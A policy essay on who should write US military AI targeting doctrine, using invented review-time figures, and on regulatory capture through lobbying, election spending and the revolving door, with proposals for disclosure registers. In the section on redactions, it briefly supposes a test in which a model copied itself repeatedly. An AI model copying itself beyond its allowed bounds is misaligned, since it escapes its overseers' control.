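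The department can demand better records. In August 2026, its chief information officer issued rules for using AI to write military software (MeriTalk, *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*). Teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they use, and AI services must let officials audit how people use them. It would make sense for the department to know at least as much about models that propose airstrikes. A similar rule for targeting software could also require the supplier's test results, a list of known failures and reports of any changes.

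Speed is also a problem. In September, Hegseth ordered faster approval of weapons that defend against drones and told lawyers to finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Anyone who rejects a request to use such a weapon must sign an explanation. If an official takes more than 30 days to respond, the requester must tell Hegseth's office. These rules are reasonable for a device that jams a drone's radio, because people could die during a delay and the lawyers know the technology. But ten days is very little time to understand a new model's errors. If the department applied the same deadline to AI targeting systems, the lawyers would have to be willing to send back incomplete files, since the ten days begin only when they have the information they need.

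### How companies already influence doctrine

Companies supply models and test results, and some also have contracts to build prototypes for the Pentagon. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed one in July 2025, worth up to $200 million. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) is based on more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, which it obtained through a lawsuit.

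All four companies agreed to give feedback on the Pentagon's strategies for adopting frontier AI. In return, they could receive briefings on military missions and threats and on the department's plans for future AI use. Their engineers and policy experts would take part in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis. Google would lead seminars on "responsible AI" and brief officials on how America's adversaries use AI. The companies would also run exercises to forecast the risks of their upcoming models and imagine new threats.

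The contracts don't give companies a say in doctrine, but whoever designs a military exercise can influence it, because doctrine often begins with the lessons officers take from exercises. If the AI in an exercise is always right, officers may conclude that checking it wastes time, but if it misidentifies a bus, they may write a rule requiring a second source.

The Pentagon has good reason to ask the companies for this help, since nobody else knows as much about what their next models will do. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects that their forecasts offer little evidence and stress dangers that suit the companies, such as an arms race. She would rely on independent assessments instead. The Pentagon could address both concerns by letting companies present their forecasts while outside testers run some of the exercises and choose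 which failures to include.

Some suppliers also work closer to military operations. In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to place engineers with the military to help staff use its system, including at the commands that run operations. An engineer who shows an intelligence officer how to use a model will also teach some habits. The Department of War also planned a working group that would include its policy and operational staff, along with leaders from AI and cloud companies, according to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).

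Outsiders can see only part of this relationship. The "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's amended contract is entirely redacted. Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that another document included a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that this document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. OpenAI says the document was a draft and that the company had rejected the clause.

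### OpenAI's principles

OpenAI accepts that companies shouldn't settle these questions by themselves. In *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (July 2026), the company said its role was to "help inform those decisions, not make them alone". It also supported legislation on autonomous weapons, domestic surveillance and other high-risk military uses.

Parts of the accompanying principles come close to doctrine. OpenAI will not support a system that selects and attacks targets without appropriate human authorisation and limits set by people. In its view, people need not approve every action, but they should make informed decisions beforehand about the type of target, the area and the length of time in which the system may operate. OpenAI allows targeting but promises closer scrutiny of systems that automate much of it. It also recognises that a reviewer may defer to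 the machine or lack the time to assess its proposals, so it considers whether people exercise real judgement as well as whether they are formally involved.

This is a thoughtful account of human control, and it is compatible with Directive 3000.09. But both depend on the word "appropriate", and OpenAI will decide what it means case by case. The company compares its decisions to court precedents, but promises only to share them internally, as far as law and security allow. An officer writing doctrine, or a senator trying to limit it, could not read them.

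The contract is also weaker than a short summary suggests. OpenAI announced a ban on using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, but the wording it published bans this only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The 2023 directive requires appropriate human judgement but doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons, so the ban may rule out fairly little. OpenAI says a later policy change would not loosen the limits, because the contract refers to the policies in force when it signed. In the published text, however, the directive's date appears in the sentence about testing, not the one about human control.

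A better safeguard is that OpenAI runs the model in the cloud with its own safety software and doesn't install it on drones or other devices. OpenAI argues that this makes fully autonomous weapons impossible, because they would need the model on board. This is a fairly strong barrier to using the model in a drone that flies without a connection, but it does much less to prevent a cloud model from producing a long list of targets that tired officers approve without really checking.

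### A thousand targets a day

An example with invented figures shows which decisions are doctrine and which are engineering. A system proposes 1,000 targets a day, of which 50, or 5%, are wrong. Ten reviewers each work 400 minutes a day, so they can spend four minutes on each target. Reviewers notice half of the errors when they spend four minutes per target and 80% when they spend ten, and they never reject a correct target.

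| Invented example | Targets reviewed | Errors among them | Errors approved | Errors as a share of approved targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four minutes each | 1,000 | 50 | 25 | 2.6% |
| Ten minutes each | 400 | 20 | 4 | 1.0% |
| Four minutes each, with a better model that is wrong 2% of the time | 1,000 | 20 | 10 | 1.0% |
| Original model with warnings; more time for doubtful targets | 1,000 | 50 | 18 | 1.9% |

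In the last row, the system marks 100 targets as doubtful, including 30 of the 50 errors. Reviewers spend 22 minutes on each doubtful target and two on each of the others, for the same total of 4,000 minutes. They catch 27 of the 30 marked errors but only five of the other 20, so they miss 18.

How long reviewers spend on each target is a matter of doctrine. Spending ten minutes on each reduces the approved errors from 25 to four but leaves 600 proposals unexamined, 570 of them correct. Some of those may be missile launchers about to fire. The department could avoid this choice by finding 15 more reviewers. An engineer can estimate how many errors each option will let through, but has no special authority to decide how many civilians' lives to risk to stop a launcher.

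Doctrine also covers when a reviewer must reject a target and who signs. A reviewer might have to reject any target without a recent image, or might be allowed to reject one only with proof that the system is wrong. The second rule would let far more errors through in the same four minutes. If a junior analyst signs, the commander may never learn how weak the evidence was, but a commander who must sign all 1,000 will soon give each one very little scrutiny.

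The supplier can handle the engineering, which means training a model with a lower error rate, making its warnings more accurate, and recording what each reviewer saw and for how long. Without such records, nobody could tell afterwards whether a reviewer had spent four minutes or four seconds on a target. But the military must decide what error rate is acceptable. Directive 3000.09 refers only to reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", without giving a number.

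A supplier's figures can also mislead a commander who looks only at percentages. With either the better model or the longer review, 1% of approved targets are wrong. But the better model's list has 990 targets and ten errors, while the longer review's has 384 targets and four errors. A more accurate model could therefore lead to more mistaken strikes if its success persuaded commanders to attack more often.

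More review time doesn't help if the reviewer and the model rely on the same bad information. On the first day of the war with Iran in 2026, an American strike hit a school and killed 120 children, according to The Intercept. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* cites CNN's conclusion that the Defense Intelligence Agency's outdated listing of the school as a military target was at least partly to blame. This doesn't show that AI caused the strike, but a reviewer who checked such a target against the same list would have approved it, however much time doctrine allowed. A rule requiring a recent and independent source would have been more useful than extra time.

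Because people select the targets in this example, the system would probably count as semi-autonomous under the 2023 directive. If it were part of a weapon, it would need testing and a legal review, but not approval from the three senior officials. The directive sets no minimum time for a person to decide.

### Should the military decide alone?

Officers know more than legislators or engineers about how a tired reviewer behaves and what the enemy will do during a ten-minute delay. They are also accountable through a chain of command that ends with an elected president. But they depend on companies for much of their knowledge of the models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the government did not design this technology and can't replicate it.

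Secrecy is a more serious weakness. The military has good reason to hide some details, because publishing the exact grounds for rejecting a target would teach an enemy how to disguise one. But that doesn't justify hiding whether the senior approvals ever happen.

A new organisation may soon take over much of this work. In September, Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to put the military's scattered drone programmes under a four-star officer. A memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 for it to begin operating (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command's approved mission includes rapidly building affordable unmanned weapons. If it also writes the doctrine for those weapons, it will have a reason to prefer rules that let it field them quickly. Doctrine on human control should therefore stay with the chairman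 of the Joint Chiefs, whom the 2023 directive already assigns to publish joint doctrine on autonomous weapons.

### What Congress could add

Congress can make rules that a defense secretary can't waive, and its members answer to voters. Its committees can examine classified evidence, so secrecy need not exclude them. But they lack the expertise to decide how many minutes of review each target should get, and an annual bill would be a bad place to set that number because it may need to change during a war.

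So far, Congress has mostly asked to be informed. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees when it changes Directive 3000.09, and a 2024 law requires reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The annual defence authorisation bill is the obvious place for stronger limits. Section 917 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the fiscal 2027 bill would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own budget and career fields, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The provision was only in the Senate version, and it was unclear whether the final bill would include it.

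That section deals mainly with who runs autonomous forces and less with what those forces may do. It would also give the new command authority over operational testing. The organisation that wanted a weapon would then help decide whether it worked, which is a poor arrangement unless someone independent can overrule that organisation.

Congress has limited time to settle this. The Pentagon planned to consult it about the command's powers by 31 December 2026, but according to the November memo, the defense secretary can delegate existing authority if Congress doesn't pass legislation. The president can create the command without a new statute, although its commander would need Senate confirmation.

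It would help if Congress wrote a few firm limits into law and left the rest to doctrine. The law could require an identifiable person to approve any target list that an AI system produces, and require the Pentagon to keep the logs and report each waiver of the senior review. A classified annual report could give the error rates and the average time reviewers spent on a target, so that the committees would know if that time had fallen, for example from four minutes to 40 seconds.

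### Supplier limits and international rules

Supplier limits have the advantage that a company can impose them before Congress acts, but the result depends on which company wins the contract. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for "lawful operational use", and its technology chief, Emil Michael, called guardrails "negotiable" with each of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026). One agreement required human oversight of missions in which AI acts with some autonomy, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026), but a soldier's duty to check a target shouldn't depend on which company supplied the software.

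Suppliers may also be unable to tell whether the military respects their limits. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the American strike on Iranian schoolchildren had involved Anthropic's tools, he said he didn't know. OpenAI's cloud arrangement should give it a better view. But The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* reports that NSPM-11 forbids vendors to disable systems that troops depend on, so a company that discovered a violation might have few options during an operation. Supplier limits are therefore most useful as a stopgap, and should expire once a statute covers the same use.

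International rules would help ease the fear that the enemy's machines will fire first, which makes every military reluctant to slow down. The law of war already applies to AI, but it doesn't specify how much human judgement an attack needs. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, but the forum works by consensus, so one major military power can block a treaty. The understanding between Trump and Xi that humans should be involved in military decisions is a start, but "involved" could include someone who only glances at a list for four seconds.

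States would find it almost impossible to verify a shared minimum review time, because satellites can't show how long an officer looks at a screen and a state could change the setting in minutes. They could more easily agree on narrow bans, such as one on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, and exchange their published doctrine so that each side knew what the other claimed to require.

The US military could get companies' advice on AI doctrine without giving them a vote. Directive 3000.09 already restricts the working group that supports the senior reviews to government employees and active-duty service members, and a group drafting AI doctrine could follow the same rule. Companies would give the group their test data and warnings in writing, with copies to the defence committees, so that legislators could see which of the companies' suggestions the military had adopted.

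## How can the public see who benefits from the rules?

A clause in an AI law can both protect the public and enrich a company, and people who read the law usually can't tell who asked for the clause. Companies have published plenty of advice on what the rules should contain, but much less about what each rule would be worth to them.

### How capture works

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) recounts the economist George Stigler's 1971 argument that regulation predictably leads to regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the regulated firms, because each firm has much more at stake in a rule than any one consumer does. Suppose a clause saves each of five developers $100 million a year and costs the American public $1 billion a year. Each developer could spend $10 million lobbying for it and still come out $90 million ahead. The public loses twice as much as the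 developers gain, but that is only about $3 a person, so hardly anyone would have enough at stake to read the bill.

Companies can capture regulators without bribing them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes policymakers who know they don't understand a technology and turn to experts at the dominant companies. Other groups could also capture an AI regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists schools, health care, lawyers and media companies among those whose economic interests AI may threaten, and any of them might want to slow AI down for reasons unrelated to safety.

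Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that favoured some goals over others. Agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials discuss, came up in 15 of the interviews, direct advocacy in 13, and influence over academic research in 10. Interviews like these can identify channels of influence, but they can't establish how much any channel changed a rule. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, warned that AI companies' influence threatens the rule of law, and in their subtitle they accused governments of complicity.

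OpenAI's June blueprint for federal law may be an example of agenda-setting. Khan points out that it limits "safety" to catastrophic risks and leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and lost jobs, the subjects of most AI regulation. She considers this choice defensible because it addresses the potential catastrophes, but also convenient for OpenAI, which sells products to the public and would have to keep paying to comply with rules on everyday harms.

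### Lobbying and election money in 2026

Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). In the same quarter of 2026 it spent $2.11 million, while OpenAI spent $1.53 million and the chipmaker Nvidia $2.15 million, each a company record, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). A watchdog group put the combined total at $7.5 million, although the three filings add up to $5.79 million. According to Infobae, the companies use different accounting methods, so their figures can't be compared exactly.

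Anthropic spent about $5.6 million on lobbying and OpenAI $3.8 million in the first nine months of 2026, based on adding the half-year figures in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). Larger technology companies have more people in Washington. Fortune (2026) reported that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together employed 307 lobbyists in early 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress. The companies want government support as well as lighter rules. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said they were also lobbying for a government industrial policy that supports the industry.

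Much more money went into elections. AI-focused super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns, spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Most of this money came from two networks with opposing aims. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

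Their biggest fight was over the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The money spent against Bores may therefore have helped defeat one supporter of regulation without electing an opponent of it. It could still make other legislators hesitate to write similar laws.

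The networks became more cautious after that. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future then lost the contested race it had spent the most on, a $4.8 million effort to elect a Republican senator in South Carolina. Its spending on safe seats may still have bought goodwill. It also supported Representative Jay Obernolte, who co-wrote the draft Great American AI Act, in his June primary, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. This doesn't show that he changed the bill to please a donor, because he may have held his views on AI before anyone offered to support him.

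### Moves between government and developers

Officials and developers also influence each other by hiring from the same small group of people. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the federal institute that became CAISI, joined Anthropic in 2025. Dean Ball worked on AI policy at the White House that year and had joined OpenAI by November 2026, when Ziosi and colleagues listed him among their advisers. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped lead the expert report that shaped California's SB 53 and later joined Anthropic, which must comply with the law. Collin Burns moved from Anthropic to CAISI, where he held the job for four days.

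None of these moves is evidence of wrongdoing, and four well-known cases can't show how common such moves are. Khan thinks a revolving door is nearly unavoidable, so she wants recusal rules, firewalls against conflicts of interest, and cooling-off periods. OpenAI's blueprint proposes fast hiring and temporary tours of duty in government but doesn't mention these protections.

Federal ethics law covers only part of the problem. Senior officials generally have to wait a year before lobbying their old agency for a new employer, but they can join a developer immediately and tell its lobbyists whom to call and which argument will work.

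### When is influence a reason to reject a rule?

A company's support for a rule is not evidence that the rule is bad. The chemical industry helped write the inspection procedures for the Chemical Weapons Convention, which made them better suited to real factories. Accusations of regulatory capture can also serve a company's interests. A developer that wants no regulation can call a rival's proposal self-serving, and may be right about the motive even if the proposal would make people safer.

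A critic has to show that the company asked for the clause, that its pressure changed the text, and that the change left the public worse off. Lobbying reports help show only that the company asked. Showing that its pressure changed the text requires earlier drafts or records of meetings, and showing that the public is worse off requires an argument about the rule itself.

One way to test the third is to look for an alternative rule that would protect the public equally well but give the company less of an advantage. Suspicion is reasonable if such a rule exists and the company fought it. If there isn't one, the company's profit may just be a side effect of a good rule.

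### Who gains from each clause?

Mandatory audits are the clearest case of a rule that burdens some firms more than others. In an invented example, an audit costs $5 million whatever the company's size, while complying separately with several states' laws costs $2 million a year.

| Invented costs | Company with $500 million in revenue | Company with $50 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Each pays for its own $5 million audit | 1% of revenue | 0.01% of revenue |
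| Both audits paid for by a levy on revenue | About $99,000, or 0.02% | About $9.9 million, or 0.02% |
| Separate paperwork for several states, $2 million | 0.4% of revenue | 0.004% of revenue |

The audit is a hundred times more burdensome for the smaller company than for the larger one. A levy would pay for the same two audits and remove that difference. So a large developer that supported compulsory audits but opposed the levy would deserve some suspicion.

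The fee alone is unlikely to keep a serious competitor out. The federal plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation, for example, covers only companies that have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year, so the audit would add at most 5% to their training costs. Delay could hurt a new company more. If it spends $30 million a month and has to wait three months for a review before selling its first model, the wait costs it $90 million, or 18 times the audit fee. An established developer can keep selling its previous model during the review.

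Revenue thresholds protect small companies, but they also give companies near the limit a reason to stay below it. Suppose a $5 million audit becomes compulsory above $500 million in revenue, and a company keeps 20% of its revenue as profit before paying for the audit. After crossing the threshold, the company would need $525 million in revenue to earn as much as it did at $500 million. Phasing in the cost would fix this. A threshold that counts only revenue also creates a risk for the public, because a laboratory with billions from investors and nothing yet on sale could escape the extra duties. Anthropic's framework partly closes this gap by also covering companies that spend more than $1 billion on AI research.

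Federal preemption of state laws would help any developer covered by several states' rules. The smallest covered companies would save the most on paperwork relative to their size, while companies below every state's threshold would save little. Large developers have more to gain from avoiding state lawsuits. People in states whose laws were stronger than the federal replacement would lose the most. A federal minimum that let states go further would keep those protections but lose some of the simplicity. In 2025, an affiliate of Leading the Future announced a $10 million advertising campaign for preemption (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025, *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

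A law that requires accredited auditors guarantees customers for the firms that get accredited. The first few could charge high prices and commit all their time to the largest developers, leaving new developers unable to get the audits they need. Khan adds that a single set of audit standards for many jurisdictions reduces duplicate work but lets industry focus on influencing one text instead of several. She sees the measurements a law relies on as the most lasting source of influence, because whoever defines a benchmark also defines what counts as dangerous. The government could publish how it chooses auditors, accept applications continuously, and examine companies itself when no auditor is available.

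OpenAI proposes banning federal use of frontier systems that have not been evaluated. The ban would give agencies some protection from untested software, and Congress would not need to create a new power, since the government already decides what it buys. But if only a few companies can get their models evaluated, the ban could in effect require agencies to buy from them, and taxpayers might then pay higher prices. Any developer should be able to get an evaluation within a fixed time of requesting one.

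OpenAI has asked for legal certainty when developers share safety information, which would benefit its large competitors too. Khan describes this as asking for protection from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors. She supports a narrow version for warnings about attacks. A broad version could let companies coordinate on when to release models and how dangerous a model may be, which might weaken competition and make it harder for other companies to enter the market. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* reports that OpenAI lobbied on antitrust protection for information sharing, among other subjects, in the third quarter.

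### Do the companies' proposals entrench them?

Critics accuse both OpenAI and Anthropic of writing rules that would protect them from competition. Khan calls the audit and evaluation requirements in OpenAI's blueprint a "tollbooth" that a startup meets just as it reaches the frontier. Whether that burden is too great depends on the threshold and on who pays for compliance, and the blueprint leaves both open. The blueprint does say that regulation should reduce risk "without locking today's industry structure into law", but, as Khan observes, it doesn't explain how to prevent that.

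According to Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, Amodei answers that Anthropic has supported exemptions for smaller firms unlikely to build frontier models, and he points to the $500 million revenue thresholds in the California and New York laws. Frazier notes that startups dispute whether these exemptions spare them higher compliance costs. A large bank, for example, could pass on costs to startups by copying the law's requirements into its contracts with every supplier.

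The exemptions are less help to a company with $600 million in revenue that is trying to catch up with one earning $50 billion. The levy and a guaranteed place in the evaluation queue would matter more to it. Both developers could support these measures at little cost, and doing so would be better evidence of their intentions than a general promise to protect innovation.

OpenAI's proposal also benefits developers by leaving them free to release a model that CAISI has criticised. Someone who looked only for barriers to competitors would miss this benefit, because a lenient rule could help large and small developers alike while the public carried the risk.

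### What the state gains

Governments also benefit from the rules they write. Officials get early access to powerful models and some influence over who else may use them, as happened with Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6. In the autumn of 2026, while the administration was promoting the White House Accord, the Federal Trade Commission sent civil demands for information to two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each demand may have been justified, but a company facing an investigation has a reason to agree when another official asks for a favour.

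The government is also a customer of AI companies, and Kommersant's *FT* mentions press reports that the administration was considering taking stakes in the leading ones. If the government owned 10% of a developer, a rule that raised the developer's value by $10 billion would add $1 billion to the value of the government's stake. Officials would have a financial reason to approve that developer's models and to be strict with its competitors. A public account of who benefits from a rule should therefore include any contracts, shares or special access that the government expects to receive.

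### What existing records show

Several American laws already force some of this into the open. Trump's White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, largely falls outside them.

| Record | What it shows | What it misses | Does it cover the task force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying reports | Spending, topics, and the agencies or houses of Congress contacted | The company's position, officials' names, and many calls by chief executives | Partly, since contacts with White House staff can count |
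| Campaign filings | Donations to super PACs and what they spend | The people behind some nonprofits and companies that donate | No |
| Public comment dockets | Written arguments sent to an agency | Private meetings, and what changed the officials' minds | Only if an agency proposes a rule on its advice |
| Advisory-committee rules | Members, meetings and papers of groups with outside advisers | Groups made up only of officials | Probably not |
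| Records requests | Emails, drafts and contracts | Classified material, trade secrets and much internal advice | Perhaps the copies that agencies hold |
| Stock-market filings | Large costs and risks at listed companies | Private companies, and costs too small to matter to investors | No |
| Published contracts | Usually the supplier, price and dates | Most detailed terms, and secret work | No |

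Lobbying reports are most useful alongside other documents. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that readers can't tell from a topic listed in a filing whether the company supported or opposed a particular provision. Readers can compare OpenAI's filing with the blueprint to see what the company wanted on antitrust. A company's positions are harder to determine if it publishes no proposals. A chief executive can also phone the president without registering, because employees who spend less than a fifth of their time lobbying generally don't count as lobbyists.

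Campaign filings have a similar gap. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's investigation, reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog alleges this broke the disclosure rules. On the other side, Anthropic gave half of the $80 million that Public First Action raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Sledge adds that Anthropic barred a nonprofit in that network from spending its gift on elections. But a restricted gift can pay for staff and research, which frees other donors' money for campaigns.

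Dockets, the public files where agencies collect comments on proposals, give a better view of the arguments. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments in 40 federal dockets related to AI. Adjusted for length, comments from universities, governments and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as those from businesses. The study therefore found little sign that companies were capturing regulators by flooding them with technical evidence through comments alone.

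That is mildly reassuring, but comments are only one way to influence rules, and citing fewer sources doesn't mean having less influence. Companies may also leave the detailed work to their trade associations, which cited legal sources at over three times the rate of businesses. Tran and colleagues excluded thousands of short comments, mostly from individuals, and had to use records requests to obtain 146 comments that agencies had not made public. They also cite Love's research on 854 federal rules, which found that in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it had not changed the binding text. Agencies may cite comments mainly to show courts that they read them.

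The Super Intelligence Force could hear from companies without creating a public docket of their comments, because it advises the president and the duty to invite comments applies to agencies making rules. The law on advisory committees requires balanced membership and generally open meetings, but it exempts groups made up only of federal officials. In 2001 Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force consulted energy companies in private, and two organisations sued for its records. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled in 2005 that the advisory committee law didn't apply unless outsiders had a vote or a veto. AI executives could therefore advise the Super Intelligence Force at length without triggering the law, as long as only officials made its decisions.

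The public has more access to the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, for which NIST was seeking members in July 2026. People can learn from its meetings what outside experts recommend, but not whether the president listens to those experts or to people he meets privately.

The Freedom of Information Act, the federal law on records requests, doesn't cover the president's closest advisers. The public generally can't request their papers until five years after the president leaves office, which for Trump's current term means 2034. But the Act does cover the agencies run by two of the officials coordinating AI policy, the director of national intelligence and the FTC's chairman. A requester might obtain those agencies' copies of a company's proposal, unless officials successfully claimed an exemption. Getting them can take a lawsuit, as it did when The Intercept requested military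 contracts.

Stock-market filings are the least useful source for seeing who benefits from individual clauses. Investors in a company with $50 billion in revenue don't need to know about a $5 million audit. OpenAI and Anthropic were also still private in the autumn of 2026, although Rosenbacke and colleagues noted in October that Anthropic was preparing to list its shares. Listing would bring more financial disclosure, but a listed company wouldn't have to tell investors how a rule affected smaller competitors.

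### Who may see the full report?

Developers have good reasons to keep some information secret. A description of how to get around a model's safeguards would help criminals, and details of its training would help competitors. But neither reason justifies hiding the information from a regulator. Companies already give the Food and Drug Administration confidential details of how they make medicines, and federal employees who disclose trade secrets without authorisation can go to prison.

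Khan proposes that companies file confidential, unredacted reports. The law would have to list what each report must contain, how often it is due and who receives it. Otherwise, a company could leave out an embarrassing result without redacting anything. The regulator would also need to restrict and record access to the reports, since an official could leak a secret or take it to her next employer.

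Someone also has to decide which redactions are legitimate. Suppose a company blacks out the prompt that led a model to copy itself, the number of times it did so, and the name of the manager who let the test continue. An arbiter might keep the prompt secret but publish the number, because the number would be little help to anyone trying to repeat the behaviour. The regulator would see the name, and the public might see it too if the manager had overruled a warning. The company should have to justify each redaction, and the arbiter should rule before the model is obsolete.

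Secrecy should also have a time limit. Rosenbacke and colleagues would require a stated reason and period for withholding anything from the public summary of a decision. For frontier AI, the period could often be short, since a training method that is valuable today may be common knowledge in two years. Information that would still help someone build a biological weapon should stay secret for much longer.

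For military information, the arbiter would need security clearance and some independence from the office that classified the document. The US government already has a panel of officials from several agencies that hears appeals when an agency refuses to declassify something. A similar panel for AI could include technical experts who know which details would help an enemy. It would probably side with the military in most cases, but officials would have to defend their redactions to someone outside their chain of command.

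### Recording who asked for what

A regulator could make capture easier to detect by publishing the reasons for each important clause and the drafts that show when it changed. Khan also wants published test methods, independent validation, and a public body with the final say over their wording. Love's findings suggest that reasons can be boilerplate, so officials should identify the words they changed after a company's request. A journalist could then compare the final rule with the company's submission.

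Rosenbacke and colleagues propose two tools for tracking decisions. A governance map lists who holds each power, who can override them, and who must hear about an override. A decision register records who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision beforehand, who made it, whether anyone could still reverse it, and what happened afterwards. The public would see who was responsible, whether anyone objected, and how the decision turned out. The evidence and the objectors' names would stay confidential so that junior staff could speak freely.

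These tools are designed mainly to show who controls AI systems, so a register of rules would also need to list who asked for each clause and who gains or pays. For the invented audit rule, the agency might record that two large developers requested a flat fee, that an agency economist proposed a levy, and that a named official rejected the levy because it would take a year longer to set up. Readers could then judge whether a year's delay was a good enough reason to reject it. If the agency recorded only that it had "considered stakeholder views", readers would learn almost nothing.

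The register could also become a burden that large companies and agencies handle more easily than small ones. It should therefore cover only decisions that change who must comply, what they must do or who may stop a model. Officials might still write an entry after the decision to make it look more careful than it was. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose completing the record before anyone acts on the decision, and counting how many decisions changed after a challenge. A register with 200 decisions, 60 challenges and no changes would suggest that the challenges were a formality.

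Under Rosenbacke and colleagues' rule for military programmes, officials may classify a record's contents but not its existence. This works for most purchases and policy waivers. But if an enemy doesn't know that a particular weapon exists, even an entry showing only its name could reveal too much. The Pentagon could give Congress's defence committees the full list and publish only the total number of decisions, challenges and overrides.

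The president could, without waiting for Congress, order the Super Intelligence Force to publish a list of its meetings with companies. British government departments already publish ministers' meetings with outside organisations, and a 1993 executive order requires the White House office that reviews draft regulations to disclose its meetings with outsiders about them. The task force's list could give the date of each meeting, the company, the people present and the rule they discussed. Where the subject was classified, the company's name and the date would usually be safe to publish.
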